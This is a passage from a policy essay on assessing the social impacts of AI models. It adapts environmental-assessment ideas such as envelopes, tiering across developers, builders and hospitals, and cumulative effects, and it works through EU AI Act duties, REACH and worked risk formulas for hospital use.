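Tests also leave out what people do with the model's help. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the evaluation group METR had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower, even though the models of the time scored well on programming tests. The experiment was small and models are now far more capable, so it is weak evidence about programmers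 today. But a prediction based on test scores would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

Developers test for some kinds of effects more than others. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They chose subjects that a developer can often evaluate without knowing how people will use the model. The version in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. The team scored each from 0, for nothing reported, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

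Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64, but that gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each subject, so a study on bias was likely to report something about bias. A developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search.

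Reporting varied by subject. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators. Outsiders rarely covered them either, since only the developer knows whom it paid and how much. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention. Reporting on environmental impacts fell from an average of 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined over the period, although it recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter.

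The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but the attitude would explain why environmental reporting could fall even after developers had shown they could do it.

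The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was. The researchers excluded tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so a developer that concentrated on those would score poorly. They also excluded effects that depend on how people use a model, including effects on trust, inequality and jobs. Even if a developer scored 3 on all seven subjects, a hospital might learn little from its report about how the model would affect patients.

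### Lists of possible uses

To cover those effects, someone has to imagine the uses. One method is to ask people to write short stories about the future. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, had 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators write scenarios about how generative AI might harm the news, and suggest remedies. The three groups emphasised different harms, which is a good reason to ask more than one group. But the researchers had already limited the subject to news. Scenario writing also doesn't estimate how likely each story is, and many people may mention a harm only because they have read about it.

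Another method is to have an AI model write the list. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreGen*, used GPT-4 to list uses of facial recognition. They gave the model 46 areas of life to cover, because it would otherwise have listed only the best-known uses. Most of the areas came from the text of the EU's AI Act, and six came from a discussion among eight colleagues. GPT-4 produced 138 uses and marked eight of them as unlikely, including tracking people's carbon footprints by their faces. It also sorted the uses by legal risk under the Act.

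To see how complete the list was, the researchers collected 75 uses from 97 published articles. The list contained 72 of them, or 96%, but the matching was loose. For example, "detect fatigue in individuals" counted as the same use as spotting tired drivers. The three missing uses included smart glasses that show the names and social media activity of the people the wearer looks at. An article had described that idea in 2011, and it is much more worrying than most of the uses on the list.

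Twenty-five developers and compliance experts then judged the results. They considered the 130 remaining uses realistic, and more than half were uses the developers had rarely come across in their work. Compliance experts agreed with the risk labels 94.5% of the time, but they saw each label before judging it and agreed only moderately with one another. The tool was probably better for reminding people of possible uses than for determining how risky each one was. Several developers said they normally start with a product someone has requested, so they have little reason to consult a list of 138 other uses.

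The comparison with published articles cannot show how well the method predicts, because GPT-4 was probably trained on many similar articles. A real test would compare a list made before a technology's release with what people did with the technology afterwards. Facial recognition is also a single ability. If a general-purpose model had 50 abilities as broad as that one, each with 138 uses, the list would have 6,900 entries before counting any uses that combine abilities, and 50 abilities make 1,225 pairs. Herdel and colleagues call complete coverage "practically unattainable" even for facial recognition.

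### Counting uses after release

Once people are using a model, its developer can count uses instead of imagining them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published large studies of this kind in September 2025.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort a large sample of messages from OpenAI's consumer users, so no researcher had to read them. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of the same month used Claude to match conversations to tasks in a US government database of occupations. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up 36% of the chatbot sample and 44% of the sample from business customers who connect their own software to the model.

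The two companies counted in different ways, but that can hardly explain the whole difference between 4% and 36%. Their customers also want different things, so a developer planning a new product can't safely rely on another company's figures, or even on its own figures from a different group of customers.

Usage records also have gaps. The OpenAI study left out business customers. Anthropic omits very small groups of conversations to protect privacy, which also hides new uses while they are still rare. The software classifies conversations using a list of job tasks, so it has to file hobbies under the nearest occupation. Neither study covers models with published weights or shows whether the advice worked. Both are also more than a year old, and people have since started giving models much longer tasks.

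### Ciphers and video games

Two uses that spread in autumn 2026 are a fair test of foresight, because few people outside two hobbies had thought much about them.

Historical ciphers are letters and diaries in secret writing that nobody can read any more. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) that people had solved dozens of them using general-purpose models. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

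Meanwhile, other hobbyists were rebuilding the source code of commercial video games. Publishers sell the finished program but usually keep the source code private, and volunteer teams used to spend years reconstructing it from the program. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026) reports that AI made this so much easier that the hobby site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work. Mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products also appeared, and their legal status is unclear.

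A long enough list of uses might well have included both, because amateurs had been using computers on old ciphers and old games for years. The areas of life that Herdel and colleagues took from the AI Act would probably not have suggested either, because lawmakers were thinking of schools, borders and banks. A historian or a game enthusiast in a scenario-writing group might have thought of them at once. But as with the Wolfcamp, identifying the use was easier than predicting its effects. A developer could not have known from even a perfect entry that most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list would be solved within weeks.

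A description of the model's abilities would have predicted speed better. Suppose a developer had written before release that the model could work for hours on a hard problem if a computer could check each attempt. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that rebuilding games suits AI agents because they can automatically compare the rebuilt program with the original. A cipher has a similar check, since the right key turns nonsense into readable French. The check is weaker for very short messages, where several wrong keys may also give readable text.

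From that one sentence, an assessor could have asked which activities are slow only because few people have the patience for them. Reasonable answers would include ciphers, games, mathematical proofs and searching software for security flaws. That is more useful than 6,900 separate entries, but to write the sentence in advance, a developer would have had to pick this ability out of many others.

The sentence also leaves out the people, so an assessor could not have learned from it that volunteers on decomp.dev valued working together, or that publishers might object to copies of their code. An assessor can infer from the ability where change could be fast, and people who know the field can then say what would be lost. A developer needs both kinds of information, and it makes sense to start with the abilities because the developer can test them.

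### An envelope for a model

A developer can use the model's abilities and the limits it controls to build something like a Rochdale envelope. Suppose a company wants to offer a new model for office work, programming and summarising hospital patients' notes, but does not know which products its customers will build. The figures below are invented.

| | Limit | A new assessment is due if |
|---|---|---|
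| Capability | The model completes at most half of a fixed set of programming tasks that take an expert eight hours, and helps no more than a search engine with a set of weapons questions | A new version, new tools or better instructions push either result past the limit |
| Access | Interface only; business customers who prove their identity; no control of bank accounts or laboratory equipment | The company wants to publish the weights, accept anonymous customers or connect such equipment |
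| Scale | 100,000 accounts; hospitals with a million patients a year between them | Either number reaches 80% of its limit, which leaves time to finish the study |
| Permitted domains | Office work, programming, and summaries of notes that a nurse checks; no ranking of patients | The company wants to add a domain, or more than 3% of sampled requests fall outside the list |

The assessors then look for the worst case inside these limits, one effect at a time. For the hospitals they can adapt the bird formula:

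harmful errors per year = N × p × (1 − a)

*N* is the number of summaries, *p* is the share with a dangerous error, and *a* is the share of those errors that nurses catch. The developer's best guess might be that there will be 600,000 summaries a year, that 0.1% will contain dangerous errors, and that nurses will catch 90% of the errors, which leaves 60 harmful errors a year. But the limits allow a million summaries. Suppose that tests can't rule out an error rate of 0.2%, and that nurses in the worst trial hospital caught only 70% of the errors. The worst case is then 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.3 = 600 harmful errors a year, ten times the best guess.

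Suppose staff who write the same million summaries by hand leave 400 such errors. In the worst case, using the model would then be worse than not using it. The developer could require every hospital to show, before connecting the model to patient records, that its nurses catch at least 85% of the errors. The worst case would fall to 300, and the 85% would become another limit. The worst-case calculation gives the developer a reason to impose this requirement before anyone is hurt, which the best guess does not.

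The worst fraud case involves many small customers, unlike the worst hospital case, which involves a few large ones with tired staff. The company prohibits fraud, but the assessors have to assume that some customers will break the rules. If one account in a thousand belongs to a fraudster, 100,000 accounts would include 100 fraudulent ones. If each can send 5,000 messages a day and the company takes three days to notice, they could send 1.5 million messages before it closes them. A limit of 500 messages a day for new accounts would cut that to 150,000, provided the company catches the fraudsters while their accounts are new.

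The autumn's surprises show a flaw in the table. Cipher solving would fall outside the permitted domains, and the 3% rule would catch it only if it became common. Rebuilding a game would be allowed because it is programming. The eight-hour limit might not prevent it, since an agent can split years of work into thousands of short pieces and check each one. A better capability limit would also cover the total work a model can finish when a computer checks the pieces. The developer might not have thought of that before October 2026, which is a good reason to test long jobs as well as hard ones.

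### Where the envelope breaks down

A developer only partly decides how capable its model will be, whereas a builder decides how tall a warehouse will be. The developer learns the rest from tests, and customers may get more out of the model than the testers did. The capability row is therefore closer to a measurement than a limit. To allow for this, the developer can set the limit above the test result and assess the worst case at that higher level.

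Also, no council holds the developer to the other rows. The developer chooses its own limits and could set them so wide that nearly everything fits. At the extreme, the worst case for a public chatbot that permits any lawful use includes almost anything, so the assessment could do little more than list disasters. The Planning Inspectorate warned infrastructure companies against descriptions too wide to assess properly, and developers who followed the same advice would start with smaller releases. The company in the example could start with five hospitals, measure how many errors their nurses catch, and widen the envelope once it knows more, though it would lose sales at first. An envelope for one model also leaves out harm that arises only from many models together.

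For some harms, a numerical worst case helps little even within the limits. If a single answer could help someone start an epidemic, capping the number of requests offers little protection. The developer has to keep the ability to give such an answer out of the model or block it reliably, and the assessment has to focus on how well the block works.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the envelope no longer applies, because the limits on access, scale and domains all depend on the developer's control. In the formula, *N* has no upper limit and *a* may be zero. Only the capability row is left, and it must now cover what a skilled team could make the model do after removing its refusals and training it further. Assessors should try this themselves. They might give a team $100,000 and three months, but somebody else may spend more, or find a cheaper method next year.

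Without a limit on scale, the assessors can't calculate the total harm, but they can ask whether the worst thing the altered model could do would be acceptable if anyone could do it as often as they liked. The answer is probably yes for a small model that translates menus, and no for one that gives real help with a biological weapon. Fraud is harder to judge because each message does limited damage, so the seriousness of the problem depends on how many are sent.

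The company could first offer the model through an interface for a year, within set limits, and study what customers do with it. That would give it better evidence than any list of uses. But those customers would have proved their identity and would know that the company could close their accounts, so their behaviour would be a poor guide to what unidentified people would do with a private copy.

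## How can assessment be divided between developers and deployers?

Even if a developer limits how hospitals may use its model, it needs the hospitals to find out how many of the model's errors their staff catch. The hospitals, in turn, need the developer to tell them which errors the model tends to make. Environmental assessors handle a similar problem with plans and projects through tiering. Assessors at each level answer the questions they are best placed to answer, then pass their findings and unanswered questions to the other levels.

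### How tiering works

Most tiering runs downward, from plans to projects. The company that wants to build forty turbines on the ridge could take a map of bird migration routes from the region's wind plan and spend its own money on counting eagles. Tiering runs upward when the region uses the company's counts to revise its plan, and sideways when a neighbouring region uses the map.

*Guidance on Strategic Environmental Assessment*, written by Thérivel and González Del Campo for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, leaves the questions of why, what and where to the plan, and how and when to the project. County Clare, for example, wanted 550 megawatts of renewable energy by 2020. Its assessors compared seven alternatives, including a different target, biomass, tidal power and offshore wind, and mapped where wind farms would be acceptable. The report on the Knockalough wind farm, in one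 of the acceptable areas, compared only the number and height of the turbines and the design of the roads.

A higher level can remove a question from the work of a lower one. If a town's planners find that waste water is not a problem in an area, builders there can cite the finding instead of studying the issue again. EU law limits this, because every project report must still cover broad subjects such as water and biodiversity. A higher level can also add a question, as Clare did by requiring a landslide study for every proposed wind farm. Or it can set standard conditions, such as the rule in a waste plan for the east of Ireland that new facilities must be at least 15 metres from the bank of any river or stream.

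Thérivel and González Del Campo warn against the common shortcut of saying that a later assessment will deal with a problem and doing nothing more about it. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a problem too early, which carries the error into every project under that assessment, as happened with US offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

An AI developer could use the same methods. It could answer questions whose answers are the same for every customer, such as what data it used for training, so that each hospital doesn't have to. It could also require every hospital to test the model on notes in the languages its staff write in.

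### What reached the projects in Ireland

In *Tiering of Environmental Assessment* (2021), González Del Campo, Thérivel and Malepe checked how much of this happens in practice. They compared nine Irish strategic reports with 12 reports on related projects, including housing, roads, wind farms and a port, and interviewed 28 specialists. The table shows how many strategic reports gave projects something to use and how many project reports showed the influence of the strategic level.

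| Subject | Strategic reports that offered something (of 9) | Project reports that showed the influence (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 4, and 2 more in part | 9 |
| Mitigation | 6 | 4 |
| Scoping | 6 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 2 |

Project assessors readily used the earlier work on alternatives. At Cherrywood, near Dublin, the assessors of a new town centre considered no other site because the plan had already fixed the location, size and use. Project assessors used the earlier work on mitigation much less, although two-thirds of the strategic reports proposed some mitigation. All three wind farms in the Clare sample were in areas the county had approved, but only one of their reports addressed the county's mitigation measures.

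Self-interest probably explains part of the difference. A company can cite a plan's choice of site to avoid comparing sites itself, whereas mitigation costs it money. One official told the researchers that people see the results of strategic assessment as something "they don't have to abide by". Hospitals could easily act like these companies, citing a developer's tests as a reason to skip their own while ignoring its advice on training staff.

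The sample is too small to show how common tiering is in Ireland. Even if the researchers had drawn the 12 reports at random, a count of 4 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 65%. They tried to find good examples, so the counts may make Irish practice look better than it is. Several reports come from the same county or city, and four predate the plans the researchers matched them with, so it is hard to tell which influenced which. On the other hand, a company may have followed a measure it read in the plan without mentioning the strategic report. The study is better evidence of where tiering tends to fail, and I expect the gap in mitigation to be at least as wide among projects not chosen as good examples.

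Only three of the nine strategic reports drew on lower-level assessments, and those three used them little. Ireland has had a public portal for project assessments since 2018, but officials told the researchers that useful information is hard to find because the reports are so long.

Tiering worked best where officials checked applications against higher-level documents. In Tramore, on the south coast, a developer applied to build 90 houses in a wood. The planner found the wood listed in the strategic report as a site of local biodiversity interest, and used the report's mitigation measures in setting those for the houses. At Cherrywood, officials compared every application with the plan's environmental objectives. In *Ripe for decision*, Therivel and González Del Campo (2021) similarly concluded, from an international review and interviews with 14 experts, that assessors at the higher level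 have to pass information down deliberately and those at the lower level have to show explicitly that they have received it.

*Raising the game in environmental assessment* (González Del Campo and Therivel, 2022) is more optimistic about the Irish cases and concludes that tiering streamlines and strengthens assessment overall. That is plausible where tiering happens, but the evidence comes from documents and interviews, not measurements of time saved or damage avoided.

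### Denmark, Brazil and Scotland

Later studies found similar gaps. Ravn Boess, Nolsøe and colleagues (2024), in *Tiering of Environmental Assessment in spatial planning*, followed one chain of documents in the Danish municipality of Skive, from the municipal plan through a local plan to the report on a biogas plant. Data on protected species and the choice of alternatives carried over well from one document to the next. The municipal plan's assessors also listed possible combined effects, and the local plan's assessors asked for a study of combined effects on bats, but the biogas report mentioned neither.

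Assessors at both planning levels in Skive left it to later assessments to improve the water quality of the streams, but the biogas report noted the streams' poor condition and proposed nothing. *Expanding dimensions of tiering* (Ravn Boess, Larsen and Kørnøv, 2026) distinguishes "delegated" tiering, in which one assessment assigns a task to another, from cases where an assessor reuses earlier findings. Delegation fails when the last assessor in the chain does not do the task, because there is no later assessor to do it.

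Danish marine planners worked in the other direction, because many projects already had assessments when the country adopted its first national marine plan. The plan's assessors reused project data on bats and porpoises, and a wind farm study of how high cranes fly. They also reused conclusions. For example, officials had decided that a wave power test site needed no full assessment, and the plan's assessors took this to mean that the site would have no significant effects. Reusing project data can save a great deal of work, but a project's conclusions need checking before anyone applies them to a larger area.

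*Addressing ecosystem services from plan to project to further tiering* (Gallardo, Rosa and Sánchez, 2022) compares the strategic report on a 175-kilometre ring road around São Paulo, Brazil, with reports on three of its sections, looking for the benefits people get from nature, such as drinking water and erosion control. Drinking water carried over best from the strategic report to the section reports, and six other benefits appeared at both levels, but the study found little evidence that considering these benefits influenced decisions about the road. The test was rather severe, since the 2004 strategic report was not organised around such benefits. But the paper also cites earlier studies that found weak links between levels of assessment in Canada, Britain and Germany, and one that found a useful influence on three European high-speed railways.

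The information needed for upward tiering often exists. Turrell (2026), in *How strategic ecosystem monitoring and assessments are relevant to the management*, counts ten project assessments for offshore wind farms in the Scottish North Sea between 2000 and 2025. Developers normally commissioned new surveys for them, and most of the reports were still on a government website in 2025.

### A chain for chemicals

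Wind farms and ring roads have few links between plan and project. A solvent may pass from its manufacturer to a company that mixes it into a cleaning product, then to a distributor and thousands of workshops, and the manufacturer cannot know everything they do with it. The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, in force since 2007, divides the assessment among them roughly as follows:

1. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year registers it with the European Chemicals Agency. From ten tonnes, it must also write a chemical safety report.
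2. If the substance is hazardous, the report covers each use the company supports and describes the conditions that make it safe, such as ventilation, gloves or a limit on hours. REACH calls this description an exposure scenario.
3. The company attaches the scenarios to a safety data sheet, which travels down the chain with the substance.
4. Each business user compares its own practice with the scenarios. If it works outside them, it generally has to assess the use itself and tell the agency.

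The safety test for many health effects is a simple ratio:

risk ratio = estimated exposure ÷ highest exposure considered safe

A use passes if the ratio of exposure to the safe level is below 1. Suppose the safe level for a solvent is 100 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and the manufacturer estimates that workers who wipe metal parts beside an extraction fan are exposed to 40, a ratio of 0.4. A bicycle factory that sprays the solvent without a fan might expose its workers to 250, a ratio of 2.5, so the sheet does not show that the factory's use is safe.

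The factory can install a fan and go back to wiping, or switch to another product. It can also tell its supplier in writing how it uses the solvent and ask for a scenario that covers spraying. The supplier must then assess the use, usually within a month or before the next delivery. If the supplier cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must tell the factory and the agency why. The factory can instead write its own safety report, which is useful if it wants to keep its process secret. Firms that use less than a tonne a year do not have to write the full report, but they must still identify and apply suitable precautions.

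A user that learns of a new hazard, or finds that the recommended precautions do not work, must also tell its supplier. Trade associations help by collecting their members' typical uses into "use maps", so that a manufacturer does not have to ask every workshop about its uses.

The evidence on how well the chain works is mixed. In its 2018 review of REACH, the European Commission concluded that the regulation was broadly working but that the quality and usability of the longer safety data sheets needed improvement. The European Chemicals Agency's enforcement forum reported in December 2024 that inspectors in 28 countries had checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets and found that 35% broke the rules in some way. Some of those faults were probably minor, and workers may not read even a correct sheet. These figures measure the quality of the paperwork, so they are weak evidence of how many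 people the chain protects.

REACH still gives users a right to an answer from their supplier and specifies who must assess a use that the supplier left out, which tiering in Ireland and Denmark mostly did not do. An AI law could copy both provisions. Copying the ratio would be harder, because a letter-writing tool has no agreed "safe level" of error. A developer can also change a model overnight, whereas a substance keeps its properties from one delivery to the next. Builders may also not want to tell a developer about a promising new use if the developer could build a competing product.

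### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The EU AI Act also divides duties along the supply chain, and it uses the term "provider" for both the developer of a model and the builder of a product. An amending regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus package, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes, including a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission.

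The amendments mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The new dates for those rules come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), and the Slovenian communications regulator explains the December 2026 changes in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. With the dates that did not move, the timetable is:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
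| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, on certain intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
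| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have EU safety rules |

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence doesn't have to provide the documentation for regulators or the information for those companies, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models must also test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report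 serious incidents and keep the model secure.

An annex to the Act lists the minimum information that builders must receive, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the formats it accepts and some facts about its data. The list does not include test results, so a builder that wants them might have to argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without them.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Most of the large Western developers signed it that summer, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code includes a standard form that separates information for those building on a model from information for regulators. Signatories also promise to answer reasonable requests for more information from those building on their models, normally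 within 14 days.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. But the chapter concerns harm on a very large scale, so a developer could follow it without testing whether the model copies a list of medicines correctly.

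### The deployer's assessment

That kind of question falls to the deployer, if the Act asks anyone. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer will have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A deployer has to describe:

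- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what harm they could suffer, taking account of the provider's information;
- how staff will oversee the system; and
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to a regulator. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or on the provider's, which is a form of downward tiering.

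These questions suit a hospital well, but the duty applies only to listed high-risk uses. The list includes tools that rank emergency patients, such as the triage tool described earlier, but not tools that write medical letters. The duty also excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

### When somebody changes the model or its purpose

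A builder that trains a model further can take on some of the developer's duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. A builder that exceeds it becomes a provider of a general-purpose model, but its duties cover only the change it made.

Few builders will come close. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

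operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a builder further trains a model with 100 billion parameters (weights) on 20,000 hospital letters and the notes behind them, about 100 million tokens (fragments of text). That takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or some 55,000 times what the builder used.

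Basing the rule on the amount of computing makes it easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from duties they could not meet. However, the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor guide to the effect of the change, since a little training can remove a model's refusals. A builder who did this might not have to assess the altered model.

The Act has a separate rule for changes of purpose. If a hospital used a letter-writing tool to rank emergency patients, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the builder's duties. The original builder would have to give the hospital information to help, unless the builder had clearly ruled out such uses. The rule resembles one in REACH, which requires users of a chemical to do their own assessment if they depart from the supplier's conditions, but it is much narrower because it applies only if the new purpose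 is high-risk. A hospital that moved the tool from adult patients to newborns might face new dangers without triggering the rule.

### Three American states

US state laws focus on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's similar law, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent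 audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws deal mainly with catastrophes. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A published framework may help a hospital decide whether to trust a developer, but the hospital will learn little from it about how to use the model safely on a ward.

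### One discharge letter

When a patient leaves hospital, a hospital doctor writes to the patient's family doctor with the diagnosis, any changes to medicines and any tests still to arrange. Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys a tool that drafts these letters from the patient's notes. A small company built the tool using a model it accesses through the model developer's interface. A draft might leave out that the hospital stopped a blood thinner. If the hospital doctor misses the omission, the family doctor may prescribe the drug again.

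| | Developer | Product builder | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can know | How it trained the model; results of general tests; when the model changes | Its own instructions to the model; which records the tool reads; error rates on sample notes; complaints from all its customers | Its patients; how staff write notes; how carefully doctors check drafts; errors that come to light on its wards |
| Must pass on in the EU | The model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, capabilities and limitations | Mostly what the contract says, unless the tool is high-risk | Mostly what the contract says, unless the tool is high-risk |
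| Should also pass on | Results on long medical records; notice of updates | Conditions for safe use; test results; errors caused by the model | New uses; dangerous drafts; how often doctors correct them |

The tool is probably not high-risk if it only rearranges what doctors have recorded. If it suggested a dose, it might count as a medical device, and the rules for AI in such products could then apply from August 2028. The hospital would not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment in either case, but it would need an assessment under EU data protection law because it handles health data on a large scale. A thorough assessment would consider inaccurate letters as well as leaks, but a less thorough one might cover only leaks.

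A responsible builder might do more than the law requires and write something like a REACH exposure scenario. The builder could state that it has tested the tool on adults with notes of up to 50 pages in two languages, and that the tool is safe enough only if a doctor who treated the patient checks the list of medicines. A hospital that wanted to use the tool for newborns would then have to ask the builder to test that use, or test it itself. However, the builder could lose the contract to a rival that promised "all patients, all languages".

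Even with good conditions, nobody in the chain has all the numbers. The harm can be estimated with a version of the formula for the nurses' summaries:

harmful letters per year = N × p × (1 − a) × (1 − g)

The first three terms work as before, with letters in place of summaries and hospital doctors in place of nurses. The new term, *g*, is the share of the remaining errors that a family doctor or pharmacist catches. With invented figures of 40,000 letters, 2% dangerous drafts, 80% caught in the hospital and half of the rest caught outside, the estimate is 40,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 80 a year.

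The hospital knows *N*. The builder estimated *p* from sample notes, which may be tidier than the hospital's. If *p* is actually 4% at the hospital, the estimated total doubles to 160. The hospital could measure *a* by having a pharmacist review both the drafts and the letters that doctors signed. But 500 drafts would contain only about ten dangerous errors, and if doctors caught eight of them, the true share they catch could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

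Twenty hospitals that pooled their reviews would have 10,000 drafts and about 200 errors. If doctors had caught 160 of them, the range for the share of errors caught would shrink to roughly 74% to 85%. This is a strong argument for sideways tiering, which has a good precedent in Ireland. Thérivel and González Del Campo describe how local authorities and developers jointly monitored birds on the Shannon Estuary for a year to support planning at six sites. The builder could organise the pooling because it knows all the hospitals, but it would have an interest in a good result. A hospital association would be more independent if its members paid for the work.

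### Questions that nobody owns

The last term in the formula, *g*, is harder to estimate. Errors that the hospital doesn't catch appear weeks later in a family doctor's surgery or a pharmacy, where staff have no contract with the builder and may not know that a model drafted the letter. They might blame a careless doctor and correct the mistake without telling anyone. The hospital would then see fewer errors than it caused, and would tell the builder that the tool was working well.

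Model updates can also go unassessed. Suppose the developer improves its model for most customers, but the new version is slightly worse at copying long lists of medicines. The developer does not test discharge letters, the builder may not retest every feature, and the hospital sees the same screen as before. The builder should probably be responsible for testing updates, because it chose the model and can compare the two versions on the same notes. It can do that only if the developer announces updates in advance and keeps the old version available long enough for the comparison.

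After several months of good drafts, a tired doctor may also start signing letters without reading them closely. The builder can see how often doctors edit drafts, but fewer edits could mean either better drafts or less careful checking. Only repeating the pharmacist's review would show which, and unless the tool is high-risk, the AI Act does not clearly make anyone responsible for doing that.

Each party can easily leave this work to someone else. The developer might tell customers in its terms to test the model for their own purpose. The builder might state in its manual that a doctor must check every draft, and the hospital might assume that the supplier has tested a product it sells to hospitals. Each position sounds responsible, but together they could repeat what happened to the streams in Skive. A contract could prevent this by specifying who does each task, by what date, and who receives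 the result.

A contract cannot settle whether the hospital should use a model for the letters in the first place. The hospital might do better to hire more medical secretaries, or to fix a records system that makes the letters slow to write. County Clare compared its alternatives for the whole county, but perhaps no one has done this for the hospital. The builder has already chosen its product, the developer has never heard of the hospital, and the hospital's buyers may have asked only which drafting tool to choose.

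## How can the combined effects of many uses be assessed?

Even if every hospital that bought the discharge-letter tool assessed it well and found the risk acceptable, the hospitals would still know little about what happens when most of a country's doctors rely on the same model. Environmental assessors call such combined results cumulative effects, which include the effects of actions that are insignificant on their own.

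For decades, US agencies used the Council on Environmental Quality's definition of cumulative effects, which covered the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out. The council's handbook for assessors, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), quotes William Odum's phrase for the combined result of many separate decisions, "the tyranny of small decisions". It gives the example of the San Francisco Bay estuary, where decisions by more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the delta.

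### How small effects combine

Suppose 300 eagles live in the region around the ridge, and the population can replace up to 15 extra deaths a year. Ten companies each propose a wind farm that would kill two eagles a year. The authority treats a project as insignificant if it kills less than 1% of the population, or three birds. All ten farms pass, but together they kill:

10 × 2 = 20 eagles a year

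That is five more than the population can replace, so it starts to shrink, although every assessor predicted the deaths correctly.

The effects of the ten farms simply add up. Effects can also interact, making the total harm larger or smaller than the sum of the separate harms. For example, if eagles that swerve around the turbines hit a nearby power line more often, the turbines and the line together kill more birds than separate studies would predict.

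A threshold is a level beyond which the response changes, here 15 deaths a year. With seven farms, 14 eagles die each year and the population holds steady, but the eighth farm raises the total to 16. The eighth farm is no more dangerous than the first, so an assessor who studied it alone would find nothing unusual. If assessors skipped the cumulative study whenever a project's own effect was insignificant, they would skip it for all ten farms.

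The US Forest Service made a similar mistake, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The agency created a categorical exclusion for all projects of up to 1,000 acres that reduce wildfire fuel, and for planned burns of up to 4,500 acres. In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth*, a federal appeals court found that the agency had not explained why the cumulative effect would be insignificant. A regulator that exempted minor uses of AI would need to explain why their cumulative effect would be insignificant, because there could be millions of such uses.

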